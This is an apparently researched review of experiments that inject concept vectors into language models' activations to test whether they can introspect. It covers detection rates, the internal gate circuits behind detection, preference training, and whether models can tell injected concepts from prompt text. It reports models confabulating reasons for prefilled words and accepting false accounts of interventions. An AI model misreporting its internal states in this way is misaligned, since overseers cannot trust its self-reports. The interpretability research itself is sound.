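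A bread vector might also make the model answer "yes" only because "yes" is the easiest way to start a reply that mentions bread. To test this, Lindsey changed the question so that a model that detected nothing had to talk about a concept of its choice. The model could then mention bread after either answer, but it still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials.

### Why the claim has to come before the word

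Suppose a researcher injects the vector for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the vector makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and depends on the injected state, but the model could have produced it without registering anything about that state. Lindsey therefore sets two further conditions for introspection. The state must influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written, and the model must represent the fact that it has the thought before it states the thought.

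A yes-or-no question comes closer to testing this. The bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely. To answer correctly, the model has to compute something about its activations, such as whether they fit the rest of the context.

Once the concept appears in the reply, a "yes" is much weaker evidence that the model noticed the injection, because anyone reading the transcript could then guess what had happened. In one trial with a later layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of its denial, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted this as a failure. Naming the concept after a "yes" is also weaker evidence than the "yes" itself, since steered models tend to bring up the concept anyway.

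### How it fails

Even at the best setting, Opus 4.1 failed in about four trials out of five. It usually missed weak injections, and it missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others. Sometimes it denied an injection, but the denial clearly showed the injection's influence. With the ocean vector, it reported no injected thought and then added that the ocean was calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust", the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and with "vegetables" it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text.

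Some other models falsely claimed to notice an injected concept. These included several variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and base models, which have had no training as assistants. No base model reported and named injected concepts more often than it made false claims.

The kind of vector also mattered. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model noticed any of them, and then it noticed 9 in 100. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one. With both random and subtracted vectors, the model named words with no visible pattern, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody can check such names, because nobody knows what a random vector represents in a model. Lindsey suspects that the model made the names up, although the detection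 may have been real.

Results also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the concept.

### From a disturbance to a "yes"

Lindsey suggested that some mechanism compares the model's activations with what the context would normally produce, but didn't look for it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey is a co-author, so the study isn't fully independent. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, using 500 concepts. When they injected concepts at layer 37, the model reported about 39% of them. Like Opus 4.1, it made no false claims. It still made none when told that injections were rare and asked to be cautious, or when told it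 would be penalized for mentioning any concept. It did make false claims when asked to write a story about an AI reporting its internal state.

Replacing the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection helps locate the layers responsible for detection. The MLP at layer 45 made the largest difference, and replacing its output reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output clearly increased false claims of an injection when copied from an injected run into an ordinary one. No single attention head seemed to matter.

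Macar and colleagues then used transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP with a large set of simpler features, to see what these MLPs compute. They found two groups of features. The first group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. The second group, which they call evidence carriers, sits mostly in the layers just after the injection. Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates.

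They tested the 200 strongest gates in both directions. Restoring the gates' normal activity in injected runs cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting the gates in ordinary runs to the activity seen in injected runs made the model claim an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the 200 features that most promoted "yes" had no clear effect. So detection seems to come from removing the usual "no" rather than adding a "yes".

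There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each contributes little. Some are tied to a subject, such as the carriers for geological terms, which respond to "granite", and others respond to interjections and informal phrases. When Macar and colleagues reset all the carriers of the main gate, the gate's activity roughly doubled.

A toy version shows how one gate can respond to many different vectors. If each carrier $k$ responds to a push along its own direction $u_k$, the activity of the gate is

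$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b - \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_k^\top r)\Big)$$

where $r$ is the injected vector, $b$ is the gate's normal activity and the weights $w_k$ are positive. Take two carriers with opposite directions, weights of 1 and $b = 5$. Without an injection, $g$ is 5. A push of 3 in either direction activates one of the carriers and lowers $g$ to 2, and a push of 5 or more turns the gate off. If no carrier responds to a vector's direction, the gate stays on and the model says "no". This may be why detection varies so much between concepts. Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none, and its gates tended to stay more active for concepts it missed.

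### The role of preference training

The base version of Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and in about 40% of trials with one at the strengths where it still worked normally. It couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial. The gates' characteristic response to injections was also much weaker in the base model, so this part of the circuit must develop mostly during later training.

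To find out when in training this ability appears, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published its weights after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that can't distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one scores about zero.

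| Model | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Published model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Published model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, retrained with DPO | +14.4 |
| Same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, retrained on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The effect depends on the contrast between good and bad answers, since training on the good answers alone doesn't help. The subject of the training data hardly matters. Macar and colleagues could leave out any one subject area without losing the effect, so the model doesn't learn this from examples about injected thoughts. They don't know why preference training works. It may teach the model to answer questions about its inner life with a firm "no", which would remove the false claims, and an injection may then disrupt that answer.

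Gemma registers more injections than it reports. Weakening its tendency to refuse requests made it report more injections, but also led to a few false claims. Macar and colleagues got better results by training a bias vector at one layer, which is itself a form of constant steering. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model report injections and name them, and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with the correct name by 54.7 points, without false claims. The vector also helped with injections in layers above its own, where it can't have changed the injected vector, so it probably just makes the model more likely to report what its existing circuit has registered.

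### Does an injection only make "yes" more likely?

An injection might simply make all of the model's answers less certain. A model that would normally answer "no" would then answer "yes" more often, whether the question is about injected thoughts or an unrelated topic.

To test whether injections make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" in general, Lindsey asked it 20 questions to which the correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?", and half were about the model, such as "Do you get tired?" Injections didn't make it say "yes" to these questions more often.

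*Detecting the Disturbance* reports a different result for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then compared its scores for "yes" and "no" just before it answered. Without an injection, "yes" scored 3.96 lower than "no". The strongest injection, at the first layer, raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the model was asked about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was asked factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the question made no difference. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) made the same comparison and also found a general bias towards "yes", but it used the same model, layers and strengths, so it adds little independent evidence.

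The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Lindsey counted answers and the Llama study compared scores. If the score for "yes" is 3.96 below the score for "no", the model picks "yes" over "no" 1.9% of the time, and a shift of 3.19 raises this to 32%. If "yes" started 10 below "no" for the question about penguins, the same shift would raise it from 0.005% to 0.11%, and someone counting answers would see no change. *Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a replication on 14 open models, also argues for comparing scores. It attributes the shifts to how confident the model was in its "yes" or "no" before the injection.

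Macar and colleagues have an answer to one version of the objection, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. Suppose the model reports an injection whenever the vector's component along some direction $d$ exceeds a positive threshold $\tau$:

$$d^\top r > \tau$$

If the model detected an injected vector $r$ only when its component along a single direction, $d^\top r$, exceeded a positive threshold $\tau$, it couldn't also detect the opposite vector, whose component is $-d^\top r$. Researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two concept vectors in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs, which a single direction can't explain. For concepts that it detected poorly, it detected both in 3.2% of the pairs.

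The researchers also looked for the direction that best separates detected concepts from undetected ones. Replacing the detected concepts' component along this direction with that of undetected concepts lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that component and swapping the rest of the vector instead lowered detection to 44.4%, so the rest matters nearly as much.

But these tests don't rule out the possibility that any large disturbance makes the model less likely to give its usual "no". In that case, opposite vectors would both lead to "yes". This is quite plausible, because many of the gates are active when the model answers "no" to questions in general. If an injection also suppresses them when the question is about something unrelated, such as penguins, the circuit is just the mechanism behind a general bias toward "yes". The causal tests described above used only the question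 about injected thoughts, so they can't show whether this happens.

Larger models provide better evidence. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tracked how the answer formed with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers to show which tokens it favours there. Even when the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in a run without one, and later layers lowered it. For ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered the ratio in most layers, whereas a general bias towards "yes" would have raised it there too.

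The objection therefore seems right about Llama-3.1-8B but not about the larger models. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, a bias towards "yes" can't explain every result. *Detecting the Disturbance* injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

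Both abilities depended on injections in the first few layers, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way up. This may be because the vector was only on the sentences in the Llama tests, so attention had to carry the information to the answer, while Opus 4.1 had the vector at the position where it was answering. It's also possible that an injected sentence just attracts attention, so the model would give that sentence's number in reply to almost any question beginning with "which". Asking an unrelated "which" question would be a useful control.

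### Questions closer to the original

A question about penguins has little in common with one about injected thoughts, so it could miss a bias specific to that unusual setting. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the researcher and the mention of 50% of trials in the prompt, and changed only what the researcher claimed to be doing. In one version, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands. In another, the question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

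Without an injection, Qwen always answered the question about the cow correctly. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent replies, and it reported having hands in 29%. Injections evidently make the model more willing to accept strange claims. But at the layers tested, it accepted these claims less often than it reported injected thoughts, so some of those reports need another explanation.

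The result hardest to reconcile with introspection came from showing the model a transcript and asking whether another model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, Qwen and Llama models that had received an injection said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald don't count the reports at those layers as introspection.

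At some earlier layers, the models answered "yes" much more often about themselves than about another model. In a previous version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that a model has direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt about another model was much longer. When they wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen itself, its detection rate fell just as low. A gap remained in many cases when they used a short prompt about another model, but they are now less confident in their original interpretation.

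### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald also argue that a model can detect an injection without detecting which concept was injected. They tested 821 concepts. The table gives each rate as a share of coherent replies, at the layers where that rate was highest.

| Model | Claimed an injection | Named the right concept | False claims in control trials |
|---|---|---|---|
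| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, the word was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. "Apple" is apparently a typical word for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability when asked to name a word. This doesn't explain Llama's guesses, since Llama almost never answers that request with "apple". If the detection signal had contained information about the injected concept, wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "rice" or "flour" for "bread".

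The grading instructions slightly weaken that argument. Any related word counted as correct, so a guess of "flour" for bread would never have appeared among the wrong guesses. The preference for "apple" is still striking, because loose grading can't produce it.

In the priming experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the prefilled "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." When a concept was injected, Qwen's rate of naming it correctly rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points. In both models, naming improved more than detection at every layer. Some gain in naming is expected, because a word in the transcript makes that word easier to say. But if the model had to recognise the concept to detect the injection, detection should have improved about as much.

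The timing of Qwen's answers supports the same conclusion. Qwen usually claimed to detect an injection within its first few words and named wrong concepts after about 12 words. It took longer to name the correct concept, about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. The model seems to say "yes" and then give a default word unless the steering has had time to overcome that default. Consistent with this, stopping the injection at the end of the prompt made little difference to detection, but for injections at later layers it made Qwen mention the concept less often.

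The results for Gemma fit this account. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, but they all act on the same gates, and a suppressed gate doesn't indicate which carriers suppressed it. The concept is still present elsewhere in the model. When Macar and colleagues prefilled a reply claiming an injected thought and let the model complete it, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Setting the gates back to normal removed most detection but only lowered this rate to 46.2%. Detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while naming improved with injections closer to the last layers.

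If a model names an injected concept only because of ordinary steering, it should name the concept equally often when nobody asks about its thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested this in models that take images as well as text, by asking for the first word that came to mind. Among the models that followed this instruction, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when the question was about injected thoughts. That model may therefore recognize the content to some extent, but the others that often detected an injection didn't reliably name the concept.

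### Other models and other states

*Did I See It or Think It?* also confirms that false claims are rare. They occurred in 3 of 972 trials without an injection. Injections didn't increase "yes" answers to false factual questions in these models either. The rate was at most 8% with an injection, compared with 5 to 10% without one or with a random vector.

Models don't detect every state that affects their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected pain states that changed what models did and could still be read from the activations where the answer forms. The models reported them no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

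Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3.1 came out before 2026, so these results can't show whether the newest models are better at noticing injected concepts. In Lindsey's study, the two most capable Claude models did best, but among the rest, more capable models did not clearly do better. Outsiders can't repeat the test on closed models because it requires access to the models' activations.

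### What the model says "yes" to

The larger models seem to detect a mismatch between their activations and the text. When the bread vector is injected, nothing in the text explains the activity related to bread. The priming experiment supports this interpretation, because a stray "Bread." in the model's turn is odd but does explain such activity, and neither Qwen nor Llama ever mistook it for an injection.

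A mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, however. A hardware error or cache entries left over from a steered conversation could also produce activations that the text doesn't explain. The model reports an "injected thought" because the prompt has described injected thoughts and offers only one alternative, an ordinary trial. When the prompt described hands or a cow, injections sometimes led the model to report those instead. A correct "yes" therefore shows that the model has detected a departure from the context, but its explanation of the departure comes from the prompt. To test whether a model can identify the source of a concept, a researcher would have to put the concept in the text on some trials and in the activations on others, and ask the model which it was.

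## Can a model tell an injected concept from words it has read?

A word in the prompt and an injected vector both reach a model's later layers as activations, so a model could mistake one for the other. This seems especially likely for Lindsey's vectors, because each came from a prompt that contained the word. An injected bread vector might make the model act as if it had read "bread". To test this, Lindsey gave models a text and an injected concept at the same time.

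### A sentence and a concept at the same positions

Lindsey gave the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, on the tokens of that sentence only. He then asked the model either to say what word it thought about as it read the sentence or to repeat the sentence. He used 50 random pairs of sentence and concept. A judge model scored the first kind of answer by picking the closest word from a list of ten, the injected one and nine random ones, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly.

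Claude Opus 4.1 could do both at medium strengths and in a certain range of layers. The best layer was also the best one for detecting injections. Lindsey also compared models, each at its best layer and strength, by the share of pairs for which both answers were right. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and every model scored well above chance.

The question about the word included "Answer immediately", and Lindsey noticed informally that the Opus models did much worse without it. Lindsey treats the experiment as showing that the ability exists, but doesn't claim that it is general.

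Lindsey proposes that different attention heads read the two kinds of information. The model may repeat the line using heads in early layers, where the cache still holds the ordinary entries for the text, and answer a question about its thoughts using heads in later layers. Or both kinds of information may be in the same layers but in different subspaces, with a separate set of heads reading each. Lindsey finds neither possibility surprising, since models routinely use different mechanisms for different requests.

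The model never has to say where a concept came from, because the researcher has already separated the two sources by asking for a thought in one prompt and a text in the other. Ordinary steering alone could also make the model name the right word, as in the earlier example with "love". The test does show that the vector doesn't overwrite the text or get into the model's copy of it.

A model that can do both tasks could work out the source by elimination. If the concept of bread is active but the word isn't in the sentence, the concept must have come from somewhere else. This requires no special access to how the concept arrived, and it wouldn't help if the sentence mentioned bread.

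### A word put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can identify the source. The model again reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher prefills the reply with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

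A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by looking up what it was about to say at the time, since the cache still holds a trace of that. Lindsey tested this by injecting the bread vector on the sentence's tokens, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word much less often and made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Sometimes the reason was so odd that the model took its claim back, but Lindsey still counted those replies as accepting the word.

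Two controls narrow down the cause. Lindsey injected a different concept on the sentence and found that the effect depended on the vector matching the prefilled word, so not just any disturbance would produce it. When Lindsey moved the injection to the question that followed the prefilled word, there was no similar effect, so a vector can't make the model accept the word merely by being active when it answers. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence.

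The best layer for this experiment was slightly over halfway up the model, and the layer that had worked best in the other two experiments had no effect. Lindsey concludes that models use several separate mechanisms, and suggests that this one uses attention heads that compare the word in the reply (the query) with what the model was about to say (the keys) and give a high score when they match. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

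In this experiment, injection misleads the model about its own intention. The word came from the user and the concept from the researcher, yet the model answers as if both were its own. Its answer isn't entirely wrong, because with a bread vector applied to the sentence, it might well have said "bread" if the researcher had let it answer. Its "yes" could combine a correct judgement that the word fits its earlier state with a wrong assumption about what produced that state.

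It's also unclear whether the model looks up a stored intention. The vector changes what later positions read from the whole sentence, so a model that rechecked the sentence to see whether "bread" was a reasonable response might also accept it. Copying the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out, because the words' associations can change while the words stay intact. Lindsey describes the two possibilities as ends of a spectrum. A sentence that really was about baking would be a useful comparison. If the model accepted "bread" just as readily after that sentence, it would be treating a concept from the text and a concept from a vector alike.

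### When only the cache carries the trace

In most detection tests, the vector is still active while the model answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed it first. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a user's message and a fixed reply containing only a pair of brackets. They then removed the vector, added a second message asking about an injection, and prefilled the answer with "The answer is". They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" rather than sampling a reply. Because the earlier reply was fixed and the vector was inactive during the answer, any effect had to come from the cache entries that the injection had altered.

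With a plain description of the experiment, the injection hardly changed the probability of "yes", which averaged 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. The researchers then added a document that explained how the cache gives a model access to its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without the injection and 39.9% with it.

vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post by the first author of *Latent Introspection*, has figures for single vectors on the same model. They help to show where the increase comes from. The table is for the "cat" vector. Its last column gives the factor by which the injection multiplies the odds of "yes" (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of any other answer). Percentages can hide a shift that starts from a very low probability, as with the question about penguins, but odds don't.

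| First message and question | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| Description and document | 0.757% | 53.125% | 149 |
| Same, with the wrong location | 3.296% | 22.266% | 8 |
| Description and filler text of equal length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 219 |
| Description and document, unrelated questions | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 5 |

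vgel.me concludes that the document doesn't work through its length alone, because the probability reaches 53% with the document and only 4% with the filler. On the odds, however, the injection has at least as large an effect with the filler. The document seems mainly to raise the starting probability, so that a shift of similar size becomes visible in the answer. Most of the gain in sensitivity over the short description would then come from length, since a longer message leaves more altered positions in the cache. This is one vector and one set of prompts, so the balance could differ elsewhere.

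The unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, all have the answer "no". The odds of a "yes" to these questions also rise, though the factor is very uncertain because the 0.001% figure is rounded. A general shift towards "yes" of that size is far too small to explain the result with the document, but it could explain the result with the short description.

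The row with the wrong location came from a debugging mistake. According to the prompt, the injection was only between the brackets of the reply, but it actually covered both messages. vgel.me counts the smaller effect as further evidence of introspection, on the grounds that the false description made the model less likely to answer "yes". But the injection also covered the brackets, so "yes" was still the right answer.

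### The model accepts a false account of what happened

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six document conditions. One description was accurate, one falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept, one mentioned only something that makes a concept "more salient", and one used poetic language about echoes. Five of the conditions used, respectively, the document on the cache, filler text, a poetic text, a cheerful text about gardening and a history of introspection in human psychology. The sixth had no document.

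They measured accuracy as the average of the true positive and true negative rates. For the accurate description with the document on the cache, this is

$$\frac{39.9\% + (100\% - 0.8\%)}{2} \approx 69.6\%$$

where guessing would give 50%. The false description did better, at 84% with the same document. The model was at least as willing to report fine-tuning that had never happened as to report the injection that had. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this to suggest that it can't determine the precise nature of an intervention. As with the claims about hands and a cow, its explanation seems to come from the prompt.

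The vague description also reached 84% with the filler text, and 68% even without a document. But the accompanying question was whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and the model could answer that from the concept itself. A long message about cats would presumably make cats salient too.

Answers to control questions with obvious answers barely shifted in either direction, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection. In several conditions, they shifted more than the answers about injection did. So an injection in the cache can also change answers the model is unsure of, on subjects unrelated to its internal state.

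Larger models didn't respond to the document consistently. With the accurate description, the document raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from about 55% to 88.6% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%. Llama's accuracy fell below chance because the injection now made "yes" less likely.

### What the layers show and the answer doesn't

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. No sign of the injection appeared in the answer until about layer 48, although the injection ended at layer 42. The gap between injected and ordinary runs was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. The last two or three layers then sharply reduced that probability. Someone who only sampled replies with the short description would therefore conclude that the model had not detected the injection.

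When the last layers lower the probability of "yes", they may be correcting a false "yes" as well as suppressing a true one. In the tests on vgel.me, that probability rose twice through the layers before it fell. The first rise, in layers 46 to 52, appeared only with strong steering and the long document. The second appeared in every condition, even without an injection, where it was weaker. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that later training, pretraining or the strangeness of the question could cause the suppression, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

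They also measured how much the model's layers contain about which concept it was. After injecting one of nine concepts, they gave the model a numbered list of the nine in shuffled order and read off its probabilities for the digits. If $X$ is the injected concept and $Y$ is the model's choice, the mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between the choice and the injected concept is zero if the two are unrelated, and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if the choice always reveals the concept. With the accurate description, it rose from 0.61 bits without a document to 1.05 bits with the document about the cache. The highest value in any condition was 1.66 bits at layer 62, equivalent to narrowing nine concepts down to about three. There, the readout was correct for programming in 99.9% of cases and for death in 89%, but never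 for cats or bread.

Because the digits are shuffled, the model can't succeed just by saying a word that the vector has made likely. But picking the right concept doesn't show that the model recognises it as injected. If the first message had been about death, the model could also pick "death" from the list, because the cache would contain that concept in either case. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and point out that the concept was easiest to recover in a condition where detection was no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, conditions with better detection tended to have better identification (a correlation of 0.68), but neither of the larger models showed a significant correlation.

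Without a list to choose from, the smaller Qwen model seems to have confused the concept with the text around it. The test on vgel.me prefilled a reply that claimed an injected thought and stopped just before naming it. The probability of "cat" reached only about 0.5% at any layer. The injection mostly raised the probability of words from the message into which the vector was injected, such as "inject", "concept" and "thought", and with the long document also the beginning of "Anthropic".

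### Finding the altered token

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares an injected concept with the written word in the same task. The model sees ten labelled tokens. On some trials, the researchers add a concept vector to one of them, and the model must give that token's label, or "none" if nothing has changed. They take the allowed answer with the highest score at the first output position as the model's response, so the model can't draw on anything it has written and no judge is needed.

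The tests covered three open models and six sets of labels (digits, letters and words, each in normal and shuffled order). The first two columns give averages over the six sets, and the third gives the range.

| Model | Found the injected token | Answered "none" without an injection | Picked the concept word when it was written in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 1–4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 2–11% |
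| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 1–4% |

For the last column, Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept word itself and injected nothing. The right answer was then "None", so an accurate model should produce low figures, as these models did. Random words gave about the same results. These models don't treat the word "bread" in a list as if someone had injected the concept there.

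The difference may still have little to do with recognising an injection as such, because the comparison is between an ordinary word and an extreme activation. A written "bread" is unremarkable in a list of unrelated words, whereas the injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they were added to. At six times the length, normalisation would shrink the original content to roughly 16% of its size, which probably leaves a state that no word would produce. Zou and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the models could spot unusual text when asked to look for it.

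The length of the injected vector isn't enough on its own, however. Random directions of the same length led the models to the right token in 0 to 7% of trials, and the models reported a change no more often than when there was none. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models react to what was injected, not merely to being disturbed. But they chose the 300 concepts that the models located best from a whole vocabulary, and they didn't select among the random directions. A fairer test would compare random directions with randomly chosen concepts.

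They also found attention heads that carry out the task. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports, and they attend to the token just after the injected one. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with one token injected, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with another, the models named the token from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the token from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%. These heads track where a change is, but nothing found so far in their outputs shows that a vector caused it.

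Even if such a mark exists, the model might be unable to put it into words. Zou and colleagues cite July 2026 work by Gurnee and others at Anthropic that characterises the representations a model can express verbally. Information about the source could be present in the activations without being among those representations.

### Asking which it was

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) put this question to models in three kinds of trial. In the first, they added a concept vector to the model's activations while it read the final question. In the second, they left the activations alone and started the user's message with a series of sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about [concept]." The third was an ordinary trial. They used 32 concepts, including sushi, justice and Zurich, and chose the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best.

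First they gave the models only two answers to choose from, an injected thought or none. Much like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely claimed an injection on ordinary trials and often claimed one on injection trials. But both models also frequently claimed one on the text trials. The table shows the share of replies claiming an injected thought for three other models.

| Model | Ordinary trial | Vector | Text |
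|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often when the concept came from the text as when it came from a vector. However, the models had no way to report that the text was the cause, and telling them that they are obsessed with sushi could loosely count as injecting a thought.

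The researchers therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with a conversational version of the instructions. (A few replies gave no valid answer.)

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
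| Text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model detected the vector in most trials but was about as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to the injection. With another version of the instructions, it chose "injected thought" disproportionately often, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. No model that had passed the two-answer test could reliably tell the two causes apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may pass the usual detection test because they are sensitive to anything irregular.

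In the text trials, Llama-3.1-70B answered "nothing" 55% of the time, even though the manipulation is written in the prompt and a person reading it would recognise it at once. These failures are better evidence about how the model read the prompt or understood the task than about its access to its own activations. A more capable model might get these trials right just by reading.

The vectors may also have made the task unusually hard. Singh and colleagues took them from the position of the concept word, and they worked best between layers 2 and 8 in models with dozens of layers. In such early layers, the activation at a word is probably still close to its embedding, so adding it to other tokens resembles replacing them with that word. Lindsey's vectors came from just before a reply and worked best in much later layers, where an injected concept might be easier to tell from a word in the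 text. Nobody has yet reported results from the three-answer test on Opus 4.1, and outsiders can't run it.

Passing this test wouldn't be conclusive either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A model could check the prompt for the concept, attribute the concept to the prompt if it was there, and report an injection if it wasn't there but something seemed odd. Lindsey's sentences allow the same process of elimination. To prevent this, a researcher could mention bread in the text on every trial and inject the bread vector on only half of them, with other concepts injected as controls. The text would then not reveal whether bread had been injected, so a model that still answered correctly would have to be using some difference between activations produced by text and those produced by injection. Singh and colleagues think that training could probably teach models to distinguish text from injections,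 but they tested only models without such training.

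## What changes if a model is trained to read activations?

If models handle vectors differently from words because no training example contained an added vector, then training on added vectors should shrink the difference. Several groups have tried this. Some train a model to report vectors that they add while it runs, and others train a model to answer questions about activations it receives as input.

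### Training a model to report an injection

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open chat models on 500 concepts to say whether someone had injected a concept, and to name it. Their vectors closely follow Lindsey's method, with 152 everyday words as the baseline. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

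In half of the training examples about injections, the correct answer named the injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a concept different from the injected one. The last quarter was split evenly between ordinary runs and runs with a random vector of the same length, and the correct answer for both was that there was no injection.

The table shows detection and identification for 121 new concepts. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which a vector pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question.

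| Model | Detected, before training | Detected, after | Named the concept, after | Gave the targeted wrong answer, before | Same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | not tested | not tested |
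| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
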